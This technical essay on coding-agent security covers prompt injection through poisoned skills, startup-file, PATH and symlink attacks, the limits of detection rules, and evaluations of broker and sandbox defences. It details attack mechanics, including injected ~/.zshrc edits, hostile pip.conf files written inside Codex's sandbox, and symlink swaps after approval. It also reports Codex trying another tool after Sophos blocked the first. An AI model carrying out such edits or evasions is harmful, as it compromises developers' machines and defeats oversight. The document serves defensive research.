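Many installers add a line to a startup file so that new terminals can find their programs. Astral, which makes the Python package manager uv, says the uv installer may update the user's shell profiles. The install script for nvm, which switches between versions of Node.js, tries to add lines to ~/.bashrc, ~/.bash_profile, ~/.zshrc or ~/.profile. Rust's installer displays a message, reproduced in a guide by Practicalli, saying that it will modify ~/.profile, ~/.bashrc and zsh's .zshenv.

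A malicious edit to a startup file can even have the same form as a legitimate one. onpath, a library that lets other programs add themselves to PATH, writes a small script in the program's own folder and adds a line to each startup file to load it, a design copied from Rust's installer. The Mac malware XCSSET also used a separate script and a startup-file line that loaded it.

Activating a Python virtual environment changes PATH in the same way as the attack with a false git that Datadog Security Labs tested. It puts the environment's bin directory, which is usually inside the project, at the front of PATH so that the python program there runs instead of the system's. npm likewise puts a project's node_modules/.bin directory first while it runs the project's scripts. Kupchik expects users to approve a change to PATH more readily than a request to run an unknown program, but gives no data.

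Links are just as common. In a repository that holds several packages, npm's workspaces feature links each package into node_modules, and the package manager pnpm builds most of that directory from links. Some ordinary links also lead out of the project. On Linux and macOS, a virtual environment's python is usually a link to an interpreter installed elsewhere, and the build tool Bazel puts links to its output directory in the project's top folder.

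| Route | Hostile change | Legitimate change with the same trace | What tells them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup file | A line in ~/.zshrc that loads an attacker's script | A line in ~/.zshrc that loads nvm | What the loaded script does |
| PATH | A project directory placed first, holding a false git | A virtual environment's directory placed first, holding python | Which programs the directory holds and what they do |
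| Symbolic link | A settings file that leads to ~/.zshrc | A virtual environment's python that leads to /usr/bin/python3 | Where the link leads and whether a program writes through it |

The last column requires reading a script or knowing what a project needs. A project often has a reason to supply its own python but rarely its own git, so the name of the replaced program is better evidence than the order of PATH. Coding agents also make the legitimate changes more frequent, because an agent asked to set up a project may run several of these installers.

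### A startup file that is part of the project

Many developers keep their startup files and other settings, known as dotfiles, in a Git repository to use them on several computers. Suppose Ana stores hers in /home/ana/dotfiles and has made /home/ana/.zshrc a symbolic link to /home/ana/dotfiles/zshrc. She opens the dotfiles folder as a workspace and asks the agent to tidy the README. A prompt injection then makes the agent add a harmless line to zshrc that prints "hello".

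The agent asks to edit /home/ana/dotfiles/zshrc. No part of that path is a link, so the canonical path is the same and lies inside the workspace. The string test and the canonical test both accept it. Opening the file with O_NOFOLLOW or RESOLVE_BENEATH also succeeds, because the kernel encounters no link and stays within the starting directory. A sandbox that confines writes to the workspace allows the edit too. When Ana next opens a terminal, zsh follows the link from her home directory to the edited file, runs it, and prints "hello".

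Ana's symbolic link is outside the workspace and points into it, the reverse of the link in the GhostApproval attacks. Inspecting the workspace won't reveal it, because the target of a symbolic link doesn't record which links point to it.

An agent can still find this link by starting from the files it needs to protect. At the start of a session, it can resolve ~/.zshrc, ~/.bashrc and the other startup files, and then compare their canonical paths with that of each requested file. For a set P of protected paths and a requested path r,

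protected(r) = canonical(r) ∈ {canonical(p) : p ∈ P}.

A rule that protects whatever file ~/.zshrc resolves to would protect dotfiles/zshrc, because ~/.zshrc resolves to it. A rule that only compares the requested path with the text "/home/ana/.zshrc" would not. Neither rule protects a file that ~/.zshrc loads, such as dotfiles/aliases.zsh, unless the agent also follows the references inside the startup file.

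NVIDIA advises that an agent should never change ~/.zshrc, even with approval. That would be too strict for this repository because Ana couldn't use an agent on the main files in her project. A prompt that identifies zshrc as her live startup file would let her accept an alias she asked for and refuse a line she didn't. Git would also show the added line in a diff, but any terminal opened after the agent saves the file would run the line, and that may happen long before Ana reviews the diff.

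Some installers let users prevent edits to their startup files. The source history of Lix, a variant of the package manager Nix, shows that its developers added this option for people who maintain their own dotfiles. Before that, the installer could modify ~/.bash_profile even if the user already loaded Nix from ~/.profile.

### Package settings that Codex wrote inside its sandbox

Package managers read settings files that name the servers they download from. A company that hosts its own packages may tell developers to add its server to pip.conf, the settings file for Python's package installer. An attacker can make the same edit with a different address.

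*Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would make such changes after loading a malicious skill. A skill is a package of instructions, code examples and scripts that an agent uses for a particular kind of task, and developers can download skills from public marketplaces. The researchers hid the harmful step in a code example or configuration template, which the agent might copy while doing its normal work. They prepared 81 skills by hand, used a model to expand the set to 1,070, and ran every skill with eight combinations of agent and model.

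Qu and colleagues got Codex, in its automatic mode, to write three hostile settings files without breaking the sandbox's limits. One pip.conf directed pip to an attacker's server, and another replaced the default package server. The third file, an .npmrc, contained a hardcoded npm access token. The sandbox allowed the writes because such files are normal in a workspace. The files remain after the session, so a later installation can download hostile code even if the agent is no longer running. The researchers list the finding as confirmed through Bugcrowd, which handles bug reports for vendors.

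The effect depends on where the files are. npm reads an .npmrc in a project's top folder. pip doesn't look for pip.conf there, but it does read one at the root of an active virtual environment, which is often inside the workspace. The researchers' account doesn't give the files' locations, so it isn't clear that all three files would have affected the next installation.

Codex carried out the harmful step in 41 of 1,070 runs (3.8%), but 653 of those runs failed because of timeouts and other technical errors. Among the 417 runs that produced a valid result, the rate was about 10%. These rates apply only once the agent has loaded the malicious skill, so they don't measure how often a developer would encounter one.

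Claude Code with the Sonnet 4.6 model carried out 25 of the 1,070 disguised instructions, but none of the plainly worded ones in a comparison test. Qu and colleagues conclude that the attacks succeeded mainly because they resembled routine work. Package and configuration attacks accounted for 18 of the 25 successes, but they also made up 53% of the samples. Their success rate was 3.1%, compared with 1.4% for the rest, but the counts are small, so this difference supports the conclusion only modestly. The only sample that all three models tested in Claude Code carried out was a nine-line script that changed pip's settings.

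In a later analysis of the same 1,070 skills, a scanner caught 90.7%. Of the 99 it missed, 27 also got past the models' own safeguards. The test included no harmless skills, so it doesn't measure how often the scanner would reject a skill that legitimately configures a company's package server.

### Why one event is weak evidence

When an agent edits a developer's ~/.zshrc, a monitor may record the developer's account using an everyday program to change a file the developer owns. An edit caused by prompt injection leaves the same record, because the attacker supplies only text and the agent makes the edit. Any harm comes later, when the developer opens a terminal. The new shell is a child of the terminal program, so its process tree doesn't lead back to the agent. Someone investigating the shell would have to connect it with an edit that may have happened days earlier.

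The sandbox doesn't help distinguish attacks from ordinary work if it permits both. In Qu's test, Codex wrote the hostile settings while staying within the sandbox's limits, so there was no blocked request to raise suspicion. Security software also sometimes blocks agents that are doing legitimate work.

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* gives examples from a week of monitoring Windows computers in June 2026. Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official site, using a Windows tool that attackers often misuse. When Sophos blocked that tool, Codex tried another that attackers also use. Cursor tried to write a script into the Windows startup folder, whose contents run when the user logs in. Sophos blocked the write but couldn't confirm its purpose without seeing the script.

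In Sophos's data, counted by affected machine, credential-access rules made up 56.2% of the blocks that resulted from agent activity, and rules about running programs made up 28.8%. These are shares of the alerts, not false-alarm rates. Sophos doesn't report the number of agent sessions or establish the intent behind every alert.

Analysts sometimes can't tell an attack from ordinary development work even with a long record of events. In July 2026, shells started by Claude Code on a Mac published a local web service through an internet tunnel and installed background jobs that restarted the service after a logout or reboot. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, examined several days of events from the machine and found that they fit both a developer managing a private dashboard and something more serious. It advises analysts to reconstruct the whole session and to record both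 explanations if the evidence supports both.

### A base-rate example with invented numbers

Suppose a company's developers run 10,000 agent sessions. The agent edits a startup file for a legitimate reason in 100 of them and for an attacker in one. These numbers are invented, because no published count exists for either kind of edit.

An alert on every edit would catch the attack, but only one of the 101 alerts, about 1%, would be correct. If each alert took ten minutes to investigate, the team would spend almost 17 hours checking them all.

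A second signal can improve this. Let a be the number of attacks and b the number of benign edits. Let s be the share of attacks that show the second signal, and f the share of benign edits that show it. If the company alerts only on edits with the signal, the expected share of alerts that are right is approximately

a·s / (a·s + b·f).

If every attack shows the signal and one in a thousand benign edits does too, the probability that an alert is correct is 1 / (1 + 100 × 0.001), or about 91%. Over 100,000 sessions, the company could expect ten correct alerts and one false one. The table shows how quickly this probability changes with other invented values.

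| Condition for an alert | Expected false alerts per 10,000 sessions | Share of alerts that are right | Share of attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any startup-file edit | 100 | 1% | 100% |
| Signal also in 1 benign edit per 10 | 10 | 9% | 100% |
| Signal also in 1 benign edit per 100 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Signal also in 1 benign edit per 1,000 | 0.1 | 91% | 100% |
| The same, but only half of attacks show it | 0.1 | 83% | 50% |

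In the last row, the alerts are still usually right, but the rule misses half of the attacks. A team that judged the rule only by the quality of its alerts might not realise this. The result also depends on how common attacks are. If only one session in 100,000 contained an attack, the 91% in the fourth row would fall to 50%.

The second signal must also separate hostile edits from benign ones within the same group. Knowing that a coding agent made the edit doesn't help, because agents made all 101. A rule from Elastic (2026) raises a "critical" alert when the process behind an existing alert, or that process's direct parent, is an AI tool. This may help a team prioritize alerts across a whole company, but it can't distinguish a poisoned agent session from a normal one.

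### What public detection rules cover

Companies and volunteers publish rules that monitoring software can use to find suspicious changes. The notes on these rules describe startup-file edits as a cause of false alarms but give no rates. Elastic's *Bash Shell Profile Modification* (2021) warns that such changes "tend to be noisy" and that each organisation will have to adjust the rule.

The rule reduces that noise by ignoring changes made by many common programs, including bash, zsh, vim and git. If an agent runs a shell command that appends a line to ~/.bashrc, the shell normally writes the line, so the rule ignores the edit. The rule also ignores programs in the Mac's /Applications folder, where Cursor is usually installed, and doesn't watch ~/.zshrc. These exclusions may be sensible for an older kind of threat, but they prevent the rule from detecting much of what a coding agent does.

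Elastic's *Shell Configuration Creation* (2024) covers more files on Linux but responds only when a program creates one, so adding a line to an existing ~/.bashrc doesn't trigger it. The rule excludes dozens of package managers and system programs, but Elastic still labels its noise level "medium", without giving a number. Matkovski's *Unix Shell Configuration Modification* (2023), a rule written in the open detection format Sigma, is broader and excludes no programs. Matkovski expects some false positives from ordinary activity by users and administrators.

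Elastic's rule *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* (2025) addresses this problem more directly by looking for programs with names such as claude, cursor and codex that touch files such as .zshrc and .bashrc. On Linux, it triggers only when such a file is created. A shell that the agent starts has its own process name, so the rule wouldn't match that shell's edits on any operating system. In the dotfiles example, the rule would also miss Ana's real startup file, because its name is zshrc without the dot.

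Elastic's *Suspicious Symbolic Link Created* rule checks uses of the Linux command ln against a list of sensitive targets, which includes users' SSH folders but not their shell startup files. Git doesn't need ln to create the links stored in a repository, so the rule wouldn't detect a malicious link that arrived with a clone. Elastic names dependency management and version control as likely sources of false alarms. It used generative AI to produce the investigation guides for this rule and its two general startup-file rules and then reviewed them, so the lists of likely false alarms may not come from alerts seen in practice.

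The closest thing to a measurement is a 2026 change note in a mirrored copy of Elastic's rules. Elastic (2026) adjusted the rule on AI tools and sensitive files "to reduce 74% noise" from a browser data file, and cut the noise in three related rules by 19% to 99%. These figures describe how many unwanted alerts the changes removed, but don't show what share of the remaining alerts is false. The 74% figure also doesn't concern startup files.

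### The signals that researchers propose

Wiz's monitoring product raises an alert when git creates a link to a sensitive file during a clone, before an agent has opened the project. It also watches for writes to sensitive files, such as the list of SSH keys accepted for login, in case the attack gets past that stage. Wiz can increase an alert's severity if a coding agent caused the activity.

Datadog Security Labs recommends considering a program's path, ancestry, working directory, environment and timing together. Kupchik suggests a simpler approach, which is to keep a baseline of programs that agents are known to use and alert on any other.

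Cohen and colleagues want monitoring software to record whether the user, the repository or the agent created each file, and which program outside the sandbox later read or ran it. The table compares these proposals with ordinary work and with the attacks described earlier. The last two columns are inferences from how each signal works.

| Signal | Proposed by | Ordinary work that could trigger it | Attack that it could miss |
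|---|---|---|---|
| Link target at clone time | Wiz | Cloning a repository of dotfiles or test files that contains such links | A link that the agent creates later |
| Write to a sensitive file | Wiz | An installer or a change the user requested | A handoff through a file that isn't on the list |
| Program path, ancestry, environment and timing | Datadog | A project's own tools starting when it opens | The real git obeying hostile settings |
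| Program outside a known set | Kupchik | A newly installed tool | A listed program with hostile arguments |
| Record of who wrote a file and what ran it | Cohen and colleagues | A developer running code that the agent wrote | A file whose origin the monitor lost |

The security vendors behind the five proposals have published neither false-alarm rates nor the share of attacks caught. The clone-time check looks promising as a second signal, since few projects have a reason to include a link to ~/.zshrc or an SSH file. But estimating f would require counting such links across ordinary repositories.

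The file record covers the widest range of attacks because it doesn't require a list of dangerous filenames. In the replaced-interpreter attack on Cursor, the monitor would record that the agent wrote the virtual environment's python file. When the editor's Python extension ran that file outside the sandbox, the monitor could connect the two events. According to Cohen and colleagues, every escape in their series leaves such a sequence, and a monitor can detect it without a prior list of the project settings that can start a program.

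Normal work produces the same sequence of events as an attack. If Ana asks the agent to create a virtual environment, the agent writes or links the environment's python file, and the extension then runs it. Developers use coding agents to write programs that they will later run themselves, so most alerts would be false alarms if one were raised every time someone ran an agent-written file. Alerting only when the agent replaced an existing interpreter would reduce the false alarms, but an attacker could have the agent create a new environment instead.

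A record of what wrote to a file also doesn't show who wanted the change. In the dotfiles example, the monitor could establish that the agent, not Ana, added the line to zshrc, but it would record the same thing if she had asked for a new alias. To tell these cases apart, an analyst would need the agent's session log, including Ana's request and the text the model read before making the edit.

Git can hide the fact that an agent wrote a change. If the agent commits the change and a developer later checks out that commit in another folder, git writes the file there. A monitor that records only the name of the writing process would attribute the change to git, just as it would a change made by one of the developer's colleagues.

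## Checking the file or program itself instead of its name

Zero-Trust Agent Cells, a research system that Commey describes in an October 2026 preprint, applies its rules before an agent writes to a file. A monitor that finds a new line in ~/.zshrc has to work out who wanted it after the agent has written it. In the research system, the agent can't open files, start programs or use the network itself, and can only send requests to a separate program called the broker. The broker identifies the file or program a request would reach, decides whether to allow access to it, and checks that it has reached the same file or program when it acts.

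### A process with almost no access of its own

The agent runs in a "cell", a group of processes inside a Seatbelt sandbox that denies everything except a short list of actions. It can load its own code and the system libraries, read its private signing key, and connect to the broker through a local socket. It can't read the workspace directly, but it can see whether a file exists and how large it is. Its messages to the language model also go through the broker, as web requests to a permitted address.

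In a cell, file edits and shell commands must both pass through the broker. This closes the gap behind CVE-2026-39861, in which Claude Code's file tools ran outside the sandbox and followed a link that a sandboxed command had created.

The broker first verifies the signature on a request, because any program running under the developer's account can connect to the socket. It then resolves the request to an object and allows the request, refuses it or holds it for a person to review. It adds a signed entry to a log before and after each permitted action. The default policy has 26 rules about paths, and the broker allows access to any workspace path that no rule covers. A person must approve reading or writing likely credentials and writing editor settings, agent hooks or shell scripts. The broker refuses direct writes to .git.

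When the broker starts a program, it generates another Seatbelt profile from the same path rules. The profile denies anything the broker would hold for review, because a running program cannot request approval.

### One file write and one git command

Suppose Ana's project contains a symbolic link named editor that leads to the .vscode directory. A prompt injection makes the agent write editor/tasks.json, which defines a harmless task that prints "hello" when Ana opens the folder. The agent sends the broker a signed request with that path and the new contents. The broker follows the link to the real path, .vscode/tasks.json, and holds the request under its rule for editor settings. The approval prompt shows Ana the real path.

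If Ana approves, the agent resends the request with the approval's identifier. The broker resolves the path again and compares the result with what she approved. It then opens the workspace directory and walks to .vscode one component at a time with openat and O_NOFOLLOW, so the write fails if someone has replaced a directory with a link. It writes the contents to a temporary file and renames that file to tasks.json. The rename would replace a link at the destination instead of following it.

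If the editor link had pointed to Ana's home directory, the broker would have refused the first request, because the resolved path must be inside the workspace.

When the agent asks to run "git diff", the broker uses the location of git that it recorded at start-up instead of searching PATH. It then checks that the first argument is a permitted subcommand. It refuses options that write files, run programs or select another repository, including shortened forms that Git would otherwise accept. This blocks the "git show" option that Fogel used to rewrite a repository's settings in Codex.

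The broker also specifies which repository git uses, so git can't discover a different one. It disables system-wide and personal Git settings and overrides 14 others, including those for hooks, pagers and editors. For "git diff", it adds options that turn off external diff programs. A repository can still define a filter program under any name, so a fixed list of overrides can't cover every case. The Seatbelt profile blocks such a program because it lets git run only programs from git's own toolchain.

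### How the design answers each route

| Route | What the design does | What the attack suite tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shell startup files | Refuses writes outside the workspace; starts programs with a cleared environment and a substitute home directory | Four attempts to change ~/.zshrc |
| PATH | Records program locations at start-up and discards the inherited environment | No attack that poisons PATH |
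| Symbolic links | Applies the rules to the resolved path and opens files without following links | Links to ~/.zshrc, a private key, credentials and editor settings |

Clearing the environment removes variables such as BASH_ENV and PAGER, along with any poisoned PATH from the developer's terminal. The broker also sets HOME to the workspace, so programs that look there for personal settings don't find the developer's. But a malicious repository could then include files that programs look for in the home directory. The Seatbelt profile would still limit what those programs could do.

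On a Mac, /usr/bin/git is a launcher that looks up the real program. The broker does this lookup once and then permits only the real program's toolchain directory. Because the broker stores the program's path instead of keeping the file open, a process outside the system could replace the file, but an agent in a cell couldn't.

These measures do not repair a startup file that an attacker changed before the session. The broker's own programs ignore the file, but the developer's next terminal still runs it. Commey excludes files that developer tools already run without any action by the agent.

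The broker requires approval to read a file with more than one hard link, and it does not start any program while the workspace contains such a file. This severely restricts projects whose package manager uses hard links.

### Approvals tied to the resolved object

An approval in this system works once and expires after ten minutes. It covers one cell, one tool, the exact parameters and the resolved object. For a Git commit, it also covers the current branch and the staged changes, so the agent can't add another file to the commit after the user approves it.

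Commey added the resolved object after finding a flaw in an earlier version. The agent asked to read cert.txt, a link to a harmless test certificate, and the reviewer approved. A script then pointed the link to .env, a file of passwords and keys. The approval still matched because the request hadn't changed.

In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) designed an approval token that records the user, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry time, and tested it on 118 recorded runs of Claude Code. The token stopped a different agent from using an approval and, in a constructed test, a different session. But because it covers only the request, it didn't help much when the request stayed the same and its effect changed. In one scenario, the user had approved a specific "git commit" command, but a hook in the repository staged every changed file first. In 9 of 20 runs, the commit included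 an edit that the user hadn't staged.

Zero-Trust Agent Cells avoids that case by turning hooks off. When Commey removed the resolved object and the repository state from approvals but kept the request fields, two more attacks succeeded. One changed a link after approval, and the other changed the staged files. The protection is weaker for merges, resets, checkouts and rebases because their approvals don't record every revision the command might use.

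Wang also constructed a PATH case, in which an approved "cat" command ran a different program that changed a file. Wang added this case too late to include it in the token's replay test, so those results don't show whether the token would have stopped the attack.

### Results for 74 scripted attacks

Commey wrote 74 attacks and a separate check for each attack's effect, such as whether a planted secret reached a server or whether a file outside the workspace changed. All 74 succeeded when no defence was in place.

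The allowlist in the comparison rejected absolute paths and "..", and restricted Git subcommands and network hosts, but didn't resolve links. A second configuration added a sandbox in which commands could read any file but write only to the workspace and a temporary directory, and had no network access.

| Attack category | Attacks | Succeeded with allowlist | Succeeded with allowlist and command sandbox | Succeeded with full system | Held for review by full system |
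|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Handoff | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| All seven categories | 74 | 66 | 56 | 2 | 14 |

The command sandbox stopped none of the handoffs, because it didn't protect any files in the workspace. The full system blocked three and held five for review. For editor tasks and agent hooks, the test only checked whether the file contained the hostile instruction. For the lookalike Git repositories and the replaced Python interpreter, the test ran the program that would trigger the attack.

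Both attacks that succeeded against the full system sent a secret to a permitted server. One encoded the secret and the other split it between two requests, so the broker's search for secret patterns missed it. Neither involved a startup file, PATH or a link.

Whether the 14 held attacks succeed depends on the reviewer. The broker shows the real object, but a busy reviewer can still approve a bad request. When Commey removed the approval step and let those requests run, 18 more attacks succeeded, the largest increase from removing any one defence.

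### Startup files and directory swaps

The attack suite includes four attempts to change ~/.zshrc:

| How the attack tried to change ~/.zshrc | Allowlist | Allowlist and command sandbox | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote to its absolute path | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Wrote through a linked directory | Succeeded | Succeeded | Blocked |
| Edited a project file that was a link | Succeeded | Succeeded | Blocked |
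| Added a line from a Python script | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |

The command sandbox stopped the Python script but not the two link attacks, because the agent's file tool wrote through those links outside the sandbox. The full system blocked all four attacks without asking a reviewer. They all tried to create persistence, so they don't test how an agent behaves when ~/.zshrc already contains a hostile line.

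None of the tested attacks poisons PATH or puts a fake program in one of its directories. The recorded program locations and cleared environment should prevent both from changing what the broker runs, but the results don't show whether they do.

The suite tests a check-to-use race. A Python script left behind a background process that replaced a workspace directory with a link to the home directory while the broker was reading a file. The broker opens each directory without following links, and the sandbox prevents programs from creating background processes. The attack failed in all 10 trials with either defence in place and succeeded in all 10 with both removed.

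Commey also recreated ten publicly disclosed incidents, including GhostApproval and Cursor's replaced Python interpreter. All ten attacks succeeded against the allowlist, and six still succeeded with the command sandbox. The full system blocked seven and held three. These tests reproduced the mechanisms without running the affected products, so they don't show how those products would perform today.

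### What the restrictions cost

The full system completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations. It asked for approval eight times, and a simulated reviewer approved every request. It failed to start another program from Python, to create a virtual environment, and to read the project's .env file from Python. The simpler configurations completed all 46 operations.

It completed four of seven longer workflows, while the simpler configurations completed all seven. One failed because a build had to start another program, and a second because it had to create a virtual environment. The third used "git commit -a", which the broker refuses because that option can include changes made after approval.

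The ban on starting other processes would cause problems well beyond this test. For example, npm starts a shell to run a project's scripts, so many JavaScript projects couldn't run their usual tests. Commey suggests that Linux could permit child processes if the system grouped them and stopped the whole group at the end of each request.

A request that did no work took about 4 milliseconds, mostly because the broker wrote a record to disk to prevent an attacker from reusing the request. Running Python took 26.4 milliseconds instead of 8.0. These delays matter little when an agent waits seconds for a model's reply, but the failed workflows are a much bigger drawback.

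### Eight flaws and a narrow test

While building the attack suite and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in Zero-Trust Agent Cells that the existing attacks had missed. Seven came from the kind of mismatch between a name and an object that the system was meant to prevent. In one case, a script wrote a build-server workflow in a directory named ci and then renamed the directory to .github, which bypassed the protection on .github. In another, the broker copied a filename into a sandbox profile without escaping it, so a specially chosen filename could add permissions.

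The remaining flaw was an ordinary error that broke "git diff". The original tests missed it because they requested only a summary of the changes. The evaluated version fixes all eight flaws, but Commey says expanding the suite kept revealing new aliases. The result of 2 successes in 74 therefore doesn't estimate how many attacks outside the suite would work.

The preprint has one author, who designed both the defence and the tests. All experiments ran on one Mac with one small Python project. The command sandbox approximated those in shipped agents, and no live agent took part. Scripted attacks are a good way to test whether a control holds after a model obeys an attacker, but they can't show whether an agent could finish a long task when the broker keeps refusing its requests. A Linux version would also need a way to protect individual files inside a writable directory, which Landlock can't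 do alone.

The race protection assumes that nothing outside the system changes the workspace during a request. A developer normally has an editor open on the same project, so this assumption may often be wrong. The handoff rules list particular files that tools are known to run, but they can't show whether an edited test or build script is safe to run later.

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) did test a defence with live agents, using a language model to judge system calls before the kernel carries them out. Across 340 attacks added to software repair tasks, the defence reduced the attacks' success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%, while the agent completed about as many harmless tasks as before. The attacks differ from Commey's, so these percentages don't show which defence is stronger.

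### CompGuard's fresh processes and cleaned environment

CompGuard, a Linux system from November 2026, takes a different approach to changes that persist between steps. Shah and Kathrotia designed it to stop attacks that combine harmless tools (*Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents*, 2026). For example, one tool might copy a password into a report, and another might send it to a server.

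CompGuard starts a fresh worker process for each turn and stops all of its processes when the turn ends, so a background program can't continue into the next turn. The worker can write to most of the workspace, but shell startup files such as ~/.bashrc and Git's hooks and settings are read-only. This prevents new lines in ~/.bashrc but doesn't remove a hostile line that is already there.

Between turns, CompGuard removes BASH_ENV and two variables that can make programs load extra code, LD_PRELOAD and PYTHONPATH. It passes on only the variables that a tool has declared it needs. Unless the tool has declared the variable being exploited, this should stop attacks like the one on Cursor, in which one command set a variable that changed what a later, approved command did. Shah and Kathrotia list PATH among the variables that tools share but don't explain how CompGuard chooses its value. If a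 tool declared PATH and the supervisor passed on the old value, a search list altered by an attacker could carry over to the next turn.

For symbolic links, CompGuard uses openat2 with RESOLVE_BENEATH, which causes less disruption than refusing every link.

CompGuard's headline block rate of 100% covers only runs in which an attack reached a restricted action. A stricter measure counts an attack as successful if it leaked any marker or changed a target file, even if CompGuard then stopped the process. By that measure, the average attack success rate was 0.8% on the main set of attacks with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

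The persistence tests involved attempts to install Git hooks, so they provide little evidence about startup files. Without a defence, 97.1% of attempts succeeded. A simple filter on the text of tool calls reduced this to 3.1%, and the full system, which adds operating-system controls, had the same rate. The one remaining case involved a change to .envrc, a file in the workspace that some developers' shells load when they enter a directory. Shah and Kathrotia say that CompGuard reversed the change and no backdoor survived. They give no separate result for ~/.bashrc or PATH.

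The command injection tests provide better evidence for the operating-system controls. The text filter alone raised the attack success rate from 57.1% to 63.3%, because the model rewrote blocked commands in forms that the filter missed. With the full system, no attacks succeeded.

All the attack tests used Gemini Flash models, and the researchers wrote the attack tasks themselves. Some of the totals also conflict. For unprotected Gemini 3.5 Flash, the results for the separate attack groups add up to 265 successes in 360 runs, but the overall figure is 258 in 354. The researchers excluded six runs from the overall figure, which can't explain a drop of seven successes. The difference is too small to change the broad result, but it makes the precise percentages less reliable.

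The agent completed 98 of 100 harmless development tasks with CompGuard and 91 without it. Shah and Kathrotia attribute the improvement to fewer timeouts, because early refusals stopped the agent from repeating unhelpful actions. The tasks used the same fixed set of 32 tools as the attacks, so the results don't show whether CompGuard would interfere with the wider range of programs in a real project.

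### Whether anyone has tested these defences together

Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on execution security published from 2023 to July 2026. Five proposed ways to isolate an agent, six proposed access controls, and two studied check-to-use races. None of the 11 papers on isolation or access control compared its defence with the other kind on a shared benchmark, so they don't show which kind stops more attacks or how much protection a user gains by combining them.

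The research on races and the research on MCP tools with misleading descriptions also did not cite each other. Rashidi argues that the two problems are closely related, because in both an agent checks something once and continues to trust it after it may have changed. Checking again immediately before use could help with either.

Another problem was that researchers usually tested their defences against attacks they had written themselves. One study in the review instead collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and looked for ways around them. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable, depending on the type of bypass. Rashidi recommends using such collections to test new defences. The review's search was not exhaustive, so it may have overlooked papers that make the missing comparisons.

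Commey's later experiments partly fill this gap because they test isolation, access rules and race defences within one system. With the broker in place but no sandbox around the agent, all ten attacks that bypassed the broker succeeded. With the full system, nine failed and one was held for review. The directory-swap trials also show two defences covering the same attack. But Commey built the other configurations as simplified versions, so the experiments don't compare independently developed defences.

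CompGuard's tests also combine several controls, but they use a different operating system and different attacks. Neither evaluation measures PATH poisoning separately. Commey has published the code, attacks and test scripts, so other researchers could test whether the broker still runs the right program when there is a fake git in ~/.local/bin or PATH is poisoned.
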